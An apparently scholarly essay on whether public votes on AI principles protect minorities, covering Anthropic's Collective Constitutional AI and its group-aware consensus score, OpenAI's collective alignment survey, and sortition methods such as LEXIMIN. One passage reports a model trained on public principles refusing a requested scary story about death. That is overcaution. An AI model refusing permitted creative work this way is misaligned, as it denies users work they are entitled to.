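Customising a model is easier than leaving it, but the developer's principles usually set the limits. A user who can get shorter answers or a different tone by asking might still be unable to change a refusal. More individual choice also doesn't give users a say in the rules that apply to everyone. In *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues criticise technology companies for using the language of democracy without considering how people could govern AI collectively.

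Defending a majority vote on the grounds that dissenters can switch models also weakens the case for holding the vote. If people who dislike a model's principles have no complaint because they can leave, they would also have had no complaint if the company had written the principles without asking anyone. Easier switching reduces both the minority's need for protection from the vote and the developer's need for a vote to justify its choice.

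### Principles that people with different beliefs can accept

Gabriel proposed several ways to find principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair. One draws on what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people endorse the same principle for different reasons. Some people support human rights because they think life is sacred, some because they see rights as a contract between citizens and the state, and some because rights promote welfare. If a principle has this kind of support, nobody has to live under values they reject. Gabriel did not think local agreement was always enough, since an oppressive practice can be popular in the society that maintains it.

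Gabriel also suggested that people behind a "veil of ignorance", Rawls's term for not knowing their own beliefs or position, would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested part of this in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, which reports five studies with 2,508 participants. Participants who did not know their position were more likely than those who did to choose principles that prioritised the worst-off, and to endorse their choice on reflection. Concern for fairness explained the difference better than political views or attitudes to risk.

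The experiment suggests that people vote differently when they cannot tell which side they will be on. But the people who are outvoted are not necessarily the worst-off. A wealthy member of a small religion may lose every vote on how a model discusses faith, and a principle that favours the poor would not help them. To protect that person, participants would have to imagine holding other beliefs as well as being poorer.

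In *A Matter of Principle* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling develop the proposal into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They argue that developers should align AI with principles produced by fair processes, because such principles can be justified to people with different beliefs. They reject two common alternatives, aligning AI with human intentions and aiming to make it helpful, honest and harmless, because neither gives enough guidance when a system affects several parties in different settings, and neither explains why those parties should accept what it does. By Gabriel and Keeling's standard, a majority vote is fair only if its organisers can justify the procedure to the people who lose, and "more people wanted it" may not be enough justification for a group that loses every time.

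But principles that everyone accepts may be too thin to guide a model. Gabriel acknowledged that people support rights against violence and interference more widely than rights to goods such as health care, which would give a model more guidance. He also cited a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what they meant. Steingrüber and Baum fear that people will agree only on a lowest common denominator. If they are right, someone will have to add more detailed principles, and some people will again be subject to principles they reject.

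### Should the public choose at all?

Steingrüber and Baum examine the argument that a democratic procedure is needed to prevent illegitimate coercion. A developer cannot show that a disputed principle is true, so giving everyone affected a say is supposed to justify it instead. The argument works only if a model's principles can coerce people, the coercion would otherwise be unjustified, a democratic procedure would justify it, and experts could not solve the problem another way. Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties with all four conditions. For example, experts might weigh rival moral theories by how likely each is to be true, or keep several differently aligned models available so that people can switch.

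The claim that matters most to an outvoted minority is that a democratic procedure justifies coercion. Equal respect may justify imposing a principle on someone who lost a fair vote and can expect to win others. It is a much weaker justification for imposing one on a member of a persistent minority, whose vote has never changed the outcome.

Schuster and Kilov doubt that current training methods give the losers even the ordinary reason to accept defeat. They compare holding a referendum on whether past substance abuse should affect a patient's place on an organ waiting list with training an AI system on the public's judgements of individual cases. Referendum voters can debate the proposal and know how their votes will count, but the people who supply the judgements don't know what policy the system will learn or how their answers will affect it. Steingrüber and Baum reply that this confuses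 the choice of principles with the technique for putting them into a model, since the public or experts could supply the input for any of these techniques. Part of the objection still applies to a vote on a written constitution, because participants can read the text but can't see how the model will interpret it.

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes broader and deeper public participation in decisions about AI. Himmelreich argues that such participation does not meet a real need for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions and uses so many resources that it creates injustices of its own. Himmelreich adds that it can produce moral blind spots and is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt people to call for it, and would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't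 Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reply that many sceptical arguments seem plausible only at first glance. They identify eight such mistaken arguments, but accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks.

Himmelreich's point about blind spots is the most relevant to minorities, because inviting more people to vote does not help a group whose concerns the majority overlooks. But officials or experts may also overlook those concerns if they make the choice instead. Steingrüber and Baum favour, at least in some settings, combining input from experts and the public with institutions that prevent any one AI system, or a set of similarly aligned systems, from becoming unavoidable.

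## What did Anthropic and OpenAI do with disagreement when they asked the public?

In 2023 Anthropic had about a thousand Americans vote on principles for a model, and in 2025 OpenAI asked about a thousand people in 19 countries to rank a model's answers. Both companies found a good deal of agreement and based their results on it. Anthropic's researchers left disputed principles out of the model's constitution, and OpenAI left disagreement among its participants for later research.

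### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic ran its experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that works on public input into AI. Huang and colleagues first described the experiment in October 2023. They explained that Anthropic employees had written Claude's constitution and that this gave the company an "outsized role" in selecting Claude's values. They presented the full paper at a conference in June 2024.

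A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography. The researchers could not match the sample by race because they depended on the company's demographic tools. They had considered recruiting through groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning, but decided a representative national sample was a more reasonable first step.

Huang and colleagues admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this screen, people sent in confused and off-topic statements. The researchers assumed the screen would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But someone can have heard of a chatbot without reading about AI or discussing it, so the screen was stricter than that figure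 suggests. It excluded people who paid little attention to AI, although AI may affect them as much as anyone.

The participants voted on statements on Polis, where they could also pass. Each had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. CIP's moderators then cut the statements to 275. They worked alone, from criteria fixed in advance, but some cuts needed judgement. One rejected statement would have barred people with a criminal record from using AI. Huang and colleagues accepted that reasonable people could disagree with such decisions.

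### Group-aware consensus

The researchers chose among the 275 statements using group-aware consensus, a score meant to stop a large group from getting a statement adopted over a smaller group's objections. To form the opinion groups, software uses principal components analysis to find the two directions along which the votes differ most, and places each participant on a map with those directions as its axes. It then groups people who are close together on the map into clusters. In this experiment it found two, Group A and Group B.

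The score for a statement *s* is the product of the levels of agreement in the groups:

GAC(*s*) = ∏ P(agree | *g*, *s*), taken over every opinion group *g*

Here P(agree | *g*, *s*) is the estimated probability that a randomly chosen member of group *g* agrees with the statement. With two groups, the score is the share of Group A that agrees multiplied by the share of Group B that agrees. Passing on a statement lowers the score as much as disagreeing does. The score is 0 if nobody in one of the groups agrees and 1 if everybody in both groups does. The 275 statements scored between 0.04 and 0.96, with an average of 0.64 and a median of 0.70.

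The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had the 95 distinct ideas they wanted, which put the cut-off at 0.723. After merging similar statements, they had 75 principles. Since neither group's share can be greater than 1, a score of 0.723 requires at least 72.3% agreement in each group, and 72.3% in one group is enough only if the other is unanimous. If agreement is equal in both groups, each needs just over 85%.

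The following examples show how the cut-off works. The fourth column assumes that the groups are equal in size.

| Agreement in Group A | Agreement in Group B | Score | Agreement overall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.81 | 90% | Adopted |
| 100% | 73% | 0.73 | 86.5% | Adopted |
| 75% | 75% | 0.56 | 75% | Dropped |
| 90% | 50% | 0.45 | 70% | Dropped |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 50% | Dropped |

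A statement can therefore fail even if three quarters of each group support it. The October 2023 account described the rule more loosely, as a threshold of consensus "within both groups". The statement in the third row would have passed if the rule had required 72.3% support in each group separately.

The cut-off was this strict partly because of the list's length, since a longer list would have needed a lower cut-off. At 0.50, a statement could pass with the support of everyone in one group and only half of the other.

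Huang and colleagues also mentioned that they could have kept every statement, with no cut-off, and used each one's score to decide how often it entered training. A statement that scored 0.45 would then have had half the influence of one that scored 0.90, instead of none. They preferred a list of the usual length because they had not changed the training method and wanted to compare the result with Anthropic's own constitution.

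### Was it a majority vote?

Caputo claims that the principles follow the majority. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo added that the process left minority views aside and that Group B's values did not enter the constitution.

The claim about the voting rule is wrong. If the two groups are equal in size, a statement supported by 90% of one and 50% of the other has an overall majority of 70%, but its score of 0.45 is far below the cut-off. Caputo points to the Polis report on the experiment, which contains divisive statements on which "the majority won". That means only that more participants agreed than disagreed, which was not enough to put a statement into the constitution.

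The claim about Group B is half right. According to Caputo, the groups were divided on questions such as whether AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and whether it should put the common good before individual preferences or rights. On the second question, the appendix to the paper by Huang and colleagues shows that the researchers excluded two opposing statements for lack of consensus across the groups. One put the interests of the collective or the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither group got its principle, whichever one favoured liberty.

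Most of the other contentious material is missing too. The researchers had marked eight of their own 21 opening statements as potentially controversial. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists all 75 principles, and only one of the eight statements has a clear counterpart there, in a principle against expanding on conspiracy theories. The other seven, which concerned respect for non-Western perspectives, marginalised communities, historical injustices, free speech, the common good, individual liberty and support for democracy, have no equivalent. The list does favour responses that encourage the common good and responses that respect human autonomy, but it does not rank either above the other.

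Group-aware consensus therefore protected each group from principles it opposed, but gave neither group the disputed principles it wanted. In the ten-person vote described earlier, every principle would score zero, because none of the four approve an A principle and none of the six approve a B principle. The six could no longer impose their list, but the four would still get none of the principles they wanted.

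A small minority can block a statement. Suppose Group B contained a fifth of the participants. If 28% of its members did not agree with a statement, it would fail even if everyone else supported it, although those members would be less than 6% of all participants. Such a rule breaks May's neutrality condition, as a two-thirds requirement does.

This power to block can also work against a demographic minority. The opinion groups disagreed about a principle that AI should prioritise marginalised communities, whose members may be few in number, and it did not become one of the 75 principles. The same rule admitted a principle about accessibility for people with disabilities, which evidently had wide support in both groups. A demographic minority did well under this rule if nearly everyone sympathised with its request.

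Caputo's phrase "substantial minorities" is still partly right. As many as 15% of participants could have failed to agree with an adopted statement if the two groups were equal in size, and almost 28% if one group were much larger than the other. Fifteen percent of American adults is about 40 million people. Some of the participants who didn't agree would have passed instead of disagreeing, and most adopted statements probably had less opposition than these limits allow. Huang and colleagues measured how divided the votes on each statement were as 1 minus the gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing. The median across all 275 statements was 0.25. If nobody had passed, that would mean 87.5% agreeing and 12.5% disagreeing, or the reverse.

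### Minorities inside the opinion groups

The score protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. Suppose the same tenth of Group A and the same tenth of Group B opposed every statement that the others supported. Each of those statements would score 0.81 and easily be adopted, so about 100 of the 1,002 participants would lose every time.

A smaller minority has even less effect. Suppose 5% of the participants, about 50 people, share an unusual religious view and all belong to a group that contains half of the sample. If they oppose a statement that everyone else supports, agreement in their group falls to 90% and the statement still scores 0.90. If the software had treated the 50 as a separate group, the statement would have scored zero.

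Such small groups are hard to detect with so few votes. The 38,252 votes average about 139 for each of the 275 statements, so a 5% minority cast about seven votes per statement. If those seven people formed a separate group, one person changing their vote would move the group's agreement by 14 percentage points. Many of the results would then depend on chance, since a different seven of the minority's 50 members might have voted differently. Adding groups would also generally lower the scores, because a statement's score is the product of the groups' agreement shares, which are usually below 1. At 90% agreement in every group, a statement scores 0.81 with two groups, 0.73 with three and 0.66 with four.

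The sparse votes also make it hard to tell whether the same people kept losing. A typical participant voted on about 38 of the 275 statements, or 14%. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes inferring the missing votes statistically, as Halpern and colleagues did, as a common solution. This assumes that a person would vote like others with similar voting records, an assumption that is weakest for people with unusual combinations of opinions. Huang and colleagues published the voting data but did not report how many of the adopted principles each participant had opposed.

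They also did not compare how demographic groups voted, because they were concerned about privacy and did not want to claim that their participants spoke for particular groups. They recognised that such an analysis could help to show whether marginalised people were adequately represented. Without it, the published results cannot show whether, for example, Black or disabled participants opposed more of the final principles than others did.

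CIP has since used the same score elsewhere. CIP's *Community Models* describes it as a way to prevent 51% of people from overruling the other 49%, which is accurate if the 49% vote alike and the software identifies them as a group. CIP worked with several communities that wrote their own constitutions, including Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers and people returning to society after long prison sentences. The former prisoners wanted a model that would always put a lawyer's advice before contact with a parole officer, because ordinary advice often puts them at risk. A national sample would have included few people likely to propose this or able to judge it.

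All three communities finished their constitutions, but their members made little use of the resulting chatbots. CIP concluded that people can usually get what they want from a personal chatbot by changing their instructions. It now thinks collective rules matter more for systems that individuals cannot control, such as a school district's AI tutors or a hospital's system for deciding which patients to treat first. These are also the systems that outvoted people are least able to avoid.

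### What the public's principles did to the model

Huang and colleagues trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. One used the 75 public principles and the other used the 58 written by Anthropic's staff. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public constitution emphasised objectivity and accessibility more, and it described behaviour to encourage more often than behaviour to avoid.

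The model trained on the public's principles had lower bias scores on BBQ, a test of how often a model relies on stereotypes to answer questions that the given information cannot settle. Its scores were lower on all nine dimensions: age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race or ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status. The improvement was especially large for disability, and the researchers thought the principle about accessibility might explain why. This is good evidence that principles with wide support can benefit demographic minorities, but the test did not measure whether the model respected the opinions of people who had lost votes.

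A second test compared the models' answers to opinion-poll questions with the answers of Americans from very conservative to very liberal. The public model's answers were less representative of every political group, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues attribute this to refusals, because the public had asked for an impartial model and the model declined to give an opinion more often. The test counts a refusal as unlike a human answer, so following the public's wishes probably lowered the score. Both models resembled liberals more than conservatives, and changing the constitution did not measurably change that imbalance.

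Paid raters also compared the models in conversation and found them about equally helpful. They judged the model trained on Anthropic's own principles slightly more harmless, but the difference was barely statistically significant. The raters came from a separate pool of workers, so their judgements don't show what participants who had opposed a principle would have thought of the models.

People could widely agree on a principle and still disagree about how to apply it. One of the 75 principles favours the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model declined and the other model wrote one. Many people who would agree that AI should not be scary might still want it to write a ghost story when they ask for one. Huang and colleagues acknowledged this possibility and suggested showing future participants examples of a model's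 behaviour.

Some principles, such as choosing the response that has "the most good qualities" or is most "worthwhile" or "acceptable", were so general that it is hard to see how anyone could oppose them. Such statements score well because they offend nobody in either group. Caputo warned that public deliberation over principles would produce vague agreement on concepts that sound good, and this criticism fits the result better than the claim about majority voting. CIP noticed the same tendency in its later work, where communities readily agreed that AI should be fair or respectful but found it much harder to say what that meant in practice.

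The researchers did not rank the principles or decide what the model should do when they conflicted. One principle favours the response most likely to follow the conversation "without filter", and another favours the one least likely to cause harm. These conflict when a user asks for dangerous information. The participants may have disagreed strongly about which should prevail, but nobody asked them, and training left the decision to the model.

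A principle could also be included and still have little effect. Huang and colleagues trained both models on the same prompts, which they later thought was probably a mistake because some of the public's principles may have had no relevant prompts. Merging similar statements had already reduced the weight of popular ideas. Participants had submitted ten versions of the idea that AI should be objective or unbiased, and the researchers condensed them into four. They debated whether to merge at all, since keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better. Merging helped less common ideas only if they passed the cut-off.

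### OpenAI's survey

Two years later, OpenAI wanted to find out where people disagreed with its existing Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), researchers recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. The participants did not propose principles or vote on them, and they did not read the whole Spec.

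OpenAI instead had each participant review between 5 and 20 prompts it had chosen, on subjects where people might reasonably want different answers. For each prompt, participants saw four responses, three of which the researchers had generated to cover a range of realistic opinions. They ranked the responses from best to worst, explained their choices, rated OpenAI's criteria for judging the answers and added their own. Participants could object to a particular answer without guessing how a model would interpret a principle such as "be respectful", but the researchers had to infer which general rule each person wanted.

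To compare the rankings with the Spec, OpenAI gave a reasoning model the document and had it rank the same responses. People agreed with this Model Spec Ranker about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements centered on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is an average, so it does not show how disagreement was distributed. The average would be 80% if every participant agreed with the ranker four times out of five, in which case everyone occasionally dislikes what the Spec recommends. It would also be 80% if 60% of participants always agreed and the other 40% agreed only half the time, which would mean a large minority has a persistent complaint. The figure also depends on how the ranker interpreted the Spec. OpenAI acknowledged that earlier training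 on human preferences had probably influenced the ranker, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the Spec's text.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposals. In the automated one, a reasoning model looked for places where people's rankings differed from the ranker's, suggested changes to the Spec and kept those that improved agreement with the participants. This test tends to favour the majority, because average agreement normally rises when a change brings the Spec into line with 60% of people and out of line with the other 40%. Caputo's criticism therefore applies more directly to this step than to Anthropic's experiment, where a statement that divided people 60 to 40 could not have reached the cut-off.

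In the other method, a researcher read the responses as a whole and wrote the proposals. A model then judged whether the participants' explanations supported each proposal, contradicted it or did not address it. Reading the explanations could reveal concerns that did not show in the rankings. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But OpenAI thought the researcher-led method would become impractical with more participants.

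OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, whichever method had produced them. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. Its reviewers considered risks that the survey could not measure, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. People had ranked individual answers without being asked to think about effects across millions of conversations, which was a good reason not to treat their rankings as binding. OpenAI also said it was less likely to change the rules with the highest authority, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users cannot override, which matter most to people who disagree with them.

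The researchers focused on preferences the participants shared. They wrote that disagreements reveal cultural divides "where no single default will satisfy everyone", and left them for future research. They suggested that OpenAI might eventually offer several sets of defaults reflecting different values. They did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what the participants had meant.

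A model still has to behave in some way when a disagreement is left unresolved. Where OpenAI's participants were divided, the existing text of the Spec, written by OpenAI's staff, remained in force. Anthropic's constitution did not address questions that divided its participants, so the model's behaviour on them depended on its other principles and on what it had learned from its training text. In both cases, a minority could avoid being overruled by the majority and still get a result that neither side had chosen.

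### Who writes the principles now

The public constitution did not replace Anthropic's own. Caputo cites an October 2023 *New York Times* report that Claude still had its original constitution, written by the company. Anthropic later reported, in its March 2024 model card for Claude 3, that it had added a principle from the public process on respect for disability rights. This principle was one of the clearest differences between the two constitutions, but Anthropic's staff chose which principle to take.

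Anthropic also wrote the long constitution it adopted in January 2026, and did not put it to a public vote. A vote on separate statements would suit that document poorly because someone might, for example, accept its conclusions but reject the reasons for them.

OpenAI's staff write the Model Spec. After the 2025 survey, the company said its next release would include the changes it had adopted. In October 2026 it reorganised the whole document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, honesty and human agency. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explained that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. This reason concerns how models work, so a survey of public preferences could not test it. OpenAI also gathers opinions through feedback forms and listening sessions, but its own reviewers decide which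 of them change the Spec.

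## Does a representative sample of participants protect minorities?

A panel that matches the public has the same majority as the public, so choosing participants accurately does not stop that majority from winning. If 10% of the public object to a principle, an accurate panel of 100 contains about 10 objectors, who lose by 90 votes to 10. A purely random draw would include between 5 and 15 objectors about 94% of the time, still far short of a majority.

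A minority view is more likely to win a majority on a panel by chance when the public is closely divided. If 45% of the public hold a view, a random panel of 100 people has a majority for it about 13% of the time. The figure is 37% for a panel of 11 and less than 0.1% for a panel of 1,000. Larger panels tend to reflect the public more precisely, which makes the minority more likely to lose.

These lucky draws would not give a persistent minority a fair share either. Suppose the public consists of two fixed camps of 55% and 45%, and one panel of 100 people votes on every principle. The smaller camp would win every vote about 13% of the time and tie every vote about 5% of the time. The rest of the time, the larger camp would win every vote.

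The political theorist Jane Mansbridge argued in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999) that when interests conflict in an elected assembly, each group should have votes in proportion to its size. But she thought this makes the result legitimate enough only if minorities' rights are also strongly protected, and if groups either share power or have interests that cut across group lines. A representative sample gives minorities proportional votes but doesn't provide these other conditions.

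### What a lottery does prevent

A lottery protects the public from groups that would turn out in disproportionate numbers for an open vote. In an open online vote, a group that makes up 2% of the public could cast half of the votes if its members were 49 times as likely as everyone else to take part. A lobby that can mobilise its supporters to vote can't arrange for a lottery to draw them. Flanigan and colleagues also cite the political theorist Peter Stone, who argued that when the selection is unpredictable, outsiders can't know whom to bribe or threaten until the draw is over.

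Self-selection is a particular risk when the subject is AI. *Mini-Public Selection* (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, 2023) describes a hypothetical panel on AI regulation whose organisers pick applicants with technical knowledge. Such a panel might be mostly young and well educated, although older people and people with little access to technology also have a stake in the rules. Anthropic required participants to have recently read about and discussed AI, which carried a milder form of the same risk.

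Lotteries also limit the organisers' control over who takes part, provided that their staff follow the procedure. In 2017 and 2018, an employee recruited seven participants for the Irish Citizens' Assembly through personal connections, and opponents of the assembly's recommendations then questioned whether it was biased. For an assembly in Michigan, Flanigan and colleagues helped the organisers to make the draw public. They prepared a numbered list of 1,000 possible panels, so every volunteer could count how many included them, and drew the three digits of the winning number from lottery machines.

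In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Its main attraction is this independence. They argue that rival companies and countries will slow down only if they trust someone to confirm that the others are slowing down too. Choosing members by lottery might help create that trust, but a worldwide lottery would leave out many small nations. Danes are about 0.07% of the world's population, so a random draw of 1,000 people would include no Danes almost half of the time.

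A large enough random sample will almost certainly include members of all but very small groups. A group that makes up 2% of the public would have about 20 members in a sample of 1,000, and there is practically no chance that it would have none. In a panel of 50, however, the chance of having none is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

A small minority is more likely to be missing from a discussion table than from the full panel. At a table of ten, a group that makes up 5% of the public has no member about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). When the group is represented, it has only one member at the table nearly 80% of the time. The panel can therefore represent the public accurately while most of its members never discuss the issue with anyone from the group.

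### From invitations to a panel

Flanigan and colleagues say that typically 2% to 5% of people invited respond, so an organiser who wants a pool of 1,000 volunteers might have to invite 25,000 people.

Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia use an assembly on climate change to illustrate how far the pool of volunteers can differ from the public. Suppose 18% of the public are "not very concerned" about the climate but only 5% of the volunteers are. A simple lottery among the volunteers would give this group about five of 100 seats. To prevent that, the organisers could set a quota of 16 to 20 seats.

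If the pool has 1,000 members, 50 of them are unconcerned. Giving them 18 seats restores the minority to its share of the public, and each of the 50 then has a 36% chance of selection, compared with about 9% for each of the other 950.

Quotas correct only the imbalances that organisers measure. A quota for people who are unconcerned about the climate can be filled by those willing to spend several days discussing it, who may have little in common with unconcerned people who threw the invitation away. The balance can also be lost if members drop out. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies how to choose substitutes in advance.

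### Sharing out the chances

Usually many panels satisfy the quotas, so organisers need a way to choose one. The older algorithms that Flanigan and colleagues examined fill the seats one at a time, favouring people who seem unlikely to make the quotas harder to meet later. This usually produces a valid panel but doesn't control each volunteer's chance of selection. Their own algorithm, LEXIMIN, instead calculates a lottery over whole panels. It raises the lowest chance any volunteer has as far as the quotas allow, then does the same for the second lowest, and so on.

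In one example, there are five volunteers for three seats, and the quotas require two young people, one old person, and at least one man and one woman.

| Volunteer | Chance under the older algorithm | Chance under LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, a young woman | 58% | 67% |
| Ciara, a young woman | 58% | 67% |
| Dan, a young man | 50% | 67% |
| Bob, an old man | 67% | 50% |
| Ella, an old woman | 33% | 50% |

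LEXIMIN gives Bob and Ella each a 50% chance of being selected, and each of the three young volunteers a 67% chance. These are the highest equal chances possible within each group, because Bob and Ella compete for the one seat reserved for an old person and the young volunteers compete for two seats.

Real panels are harder because there are so many possibilities. The number of ways to choose 100 people from 1,000 has 140 digits. LEXIMIN avoids listing every possible panel. It starts with a few valid panels and calculates the fairest lottery over those, then adds whichever valid panel would improve fairness most and recalculates, until no further panel would help. Flanigan and colleagues proved that a maximally fair lottery never needs more panels than the number of volunteers plus one.

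LEXIMIN and the older algorithm were both tested on the volunteer pools for ten real panels in Europe and North America. On nine of them, the older algorithm gave at least one volunteer almost no chance of being selected. LEXIMIN gave even the least likely volunteer between 26% and 65% of the chance an equal lottery would have given everyone. In a typical pool, 46% of the volunteers had a lower chance under the older algorithm than anyone had under LEXIMIN.

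The older algorithm could give a person with an unusual combination of traits almost no chance of selection. Flanigan and colleagues imagine a pool of 1,000 conservative men, 999 liberal women and one conservative woman. The panel has 200 seats and must include at least 99 women, 99 men, 99 liberals and 99 conservatives. It is possible to give everyone a 10% chance, but the algorithm alternates between liberal women and conservative men, and selects the conservative woman at most 0.2% of the time.

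LEXIMIN corrects that kind of exclusion but doesn't change how many seats a quota gives each group. If the quotas reserve 18 seats for people unconcerned about the climate, LEXIMIN makes selection for those seats fairer, but the 18 people chosen will still be a minority when the panel votes.

Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, report that volunteers can sometimes guarantee themselves a seat under LEXIMIN by lying about their traits, because the algorithm raises low chances of selection without regard for high ones. This matters for quotas on opinions, which are harder for organisers to check than age. In the climate example, a concerned volunteer who claimed to be unconcerned could raise their chance of selection from about 9% to about 35%. If selected, they would take a seat intended for the minority, and the panel would still appear to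 meet its quota.

### Matching traits without matching opinions

A panel that matches the public on traits such as age, sex and region may not match its opinions, because people who share those traits may still disagree. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) tested how much matching a panel on such traits helps it match the public's opinions. They repeatedly drew panels of 40 from a pool of 1,151 people in a British survey and compared each panel's concern about climate change with that of the whole pool.

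In panels drawn entirely at random, an average of 3.8 of the 40 seats would have had to go to someone with a different level of climate concern for the panel to match the pool. Quotas on seven demographic traits left this figure at 3.8. Adding a quota on party support, which is moderately associated with climate concern, reduced it only to 3.6. A quota on climate concern itself reduced it to 1.4.

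The result shows that demographic quotas do little to reduce the role of luck in a small panel. The researchers compared each panel with the pool, not with the British public, so they didn't test whether quotas reduce bias from self-selection. If graduates volunteered more often and worried more about the climate, a quota on education could correct part of the resulting bias.

Setting quotas on opinions would be harder for a vote on AI principles. Before the panel met, organisers would need to know how the public's opinions were distributed, but Anthropic's participants wrote most of their statements during the process. A quota on general political outlook is more practical, but that outlook may predict opinions about AI no better than party support predicted climate concern. Even a perfect quota would only make the panel reflect the public more accurately. If it allowed between 44 and 46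 of 100 seats for a view held by 45% of the public, people with that view would lose their 13% chance of getting a majority of seats by luck.

Quotas on single traits can also get combinations of traits wrong. Suppose that half of the public live in the countryside, half are conservative, and 40% are both. A panel can meet both quotas exactly even if only 25% of its members are rural conservatives. Flanigan and colleagues found errors of this kind when they compared the expected membership of a British panel with a national survey. Most pairs of traits appeared in roughly the right proportions, but a few were off by more than 15 percentage points. The selection tended to combine traits as if they were unrelated, even when they go together in the population.

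Organisers can set quotas for one or two important combinations of traits, but not for all of them. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) points out that six traits with three categories each produce 729 groups. A typical panel has far fewer seats. For permanent assemblies, the paper proposes representing small groups over a series of panels instead of on every one. That would help if successive panels revise a constitution, but if a developer holds only one vote, most of the 729 groups would never be represented.

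Algorithms also differ in how they treat groups without a quota. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) studied 86 real selections, leaving out one category of quotas at a time to see whether the panels would still meet those quotas. For many of the omitted categories, LEXIMIN had zero probability of meeting the quotas, because it draws from a small set of panels and none of them met them.

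Their alternative gives every valid panel the same chance. This is equivalent to drawing whole panels at random until one meets the quotas, although the software uses a much faster method. The alternative scored about 11% higher than LEXIMIN on a measure of how many different combinations of traits a panel contains. But it was less fair to individuals, since the volunteer least likely to be chosen had an average chance of 3.4%, compared with 8.0% under LEXIMIN. A third version aims to give each volunteer the same chance as under LEXIMIN and randomises everything else. It kept nearly all of the extra variety, but was too slow to run on many of the selections.

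### Can one member speak for a group?

A minority's seats may matter more for what their holders say in discussion than for how they vote. Theorists of descriptive representation make the case for this. Descriptive representation means that representatives resemble the people they represent, either visibly, such as in skin colour, or in experience, such as having worked on a farm.

Mansbridge argued that discussion needs descriptive representation more than voting does. A right-handed politician will vote for the interests of left-handed people if they might otherwise remove that politician at the next election, but will find it harder to notice that a surgical instrument is awkward to use with the left hand. Shared experience is most valuable when a group distrusts outsiders or when its members have not yet worked out what they want. This second condition probably holds for many questions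 about how a chatbot should behave, because few groups have had time to form a position on them.

Mansbridge's argument about voting depends on re-election, which members of a panel chosen by lottery never face. They therefore lack that reason to vote for anyone else's interests. A small group on the panel depends on its own few votes and whatever sympathy it can win from other members.

Anne Phillips made a related argument in *The Politics of Presence* (1995). Voters can choose a party for its programme, but representatives also settle many questions the programme didn't cover, so it matters who the representatives are. Phillips also treated a group's low numbers in a legislature as a sign that something might be silencing it. In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), Iris Marion Young distinguished a group's perspective from its opinions. People in a similar social position tend to notice similar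 problems and ask similar questions, but may answer them differently. On Young's account, a disabled panel member might see sooner than others how a principle would affect disabled users, but still disagree with other disabled people about whether to adopt it.

All three theorists recognised the danger of assuming that a group has a single point of view. Mansbridge quotes Young's remark that resembling one's constituents "says nothing about what the representative does". She also describes research on New Hampshire, which then had the highest proportion of women legislators of any American state, showing that most of those women did not see themselves as acting for women. A panel member chosen by lottery has even less claim than a legislator to speak for a group, because the group's members did not choose that person and cannot remove them. If the only Muslim on a panel supports a principle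 about religion, the other members may wrongly conclude that Muslims in general support it.

Having several members from a group reduces this danger because they can disagree in front of the others. Mansbridge accepted that one person might in theory be enough to bring a perspective into a discussion, but wanted more for practical reasons. People may need allies before they will defend an unpopular position, and the majority may need to hear a concern from more than one person before believing it is widely shared. A group also needs enough members to spread across the small meetings where much of the work happens. A group that makes up 5% of the population would have five people on a proportional 100-member panel, too few to cover ten tables.

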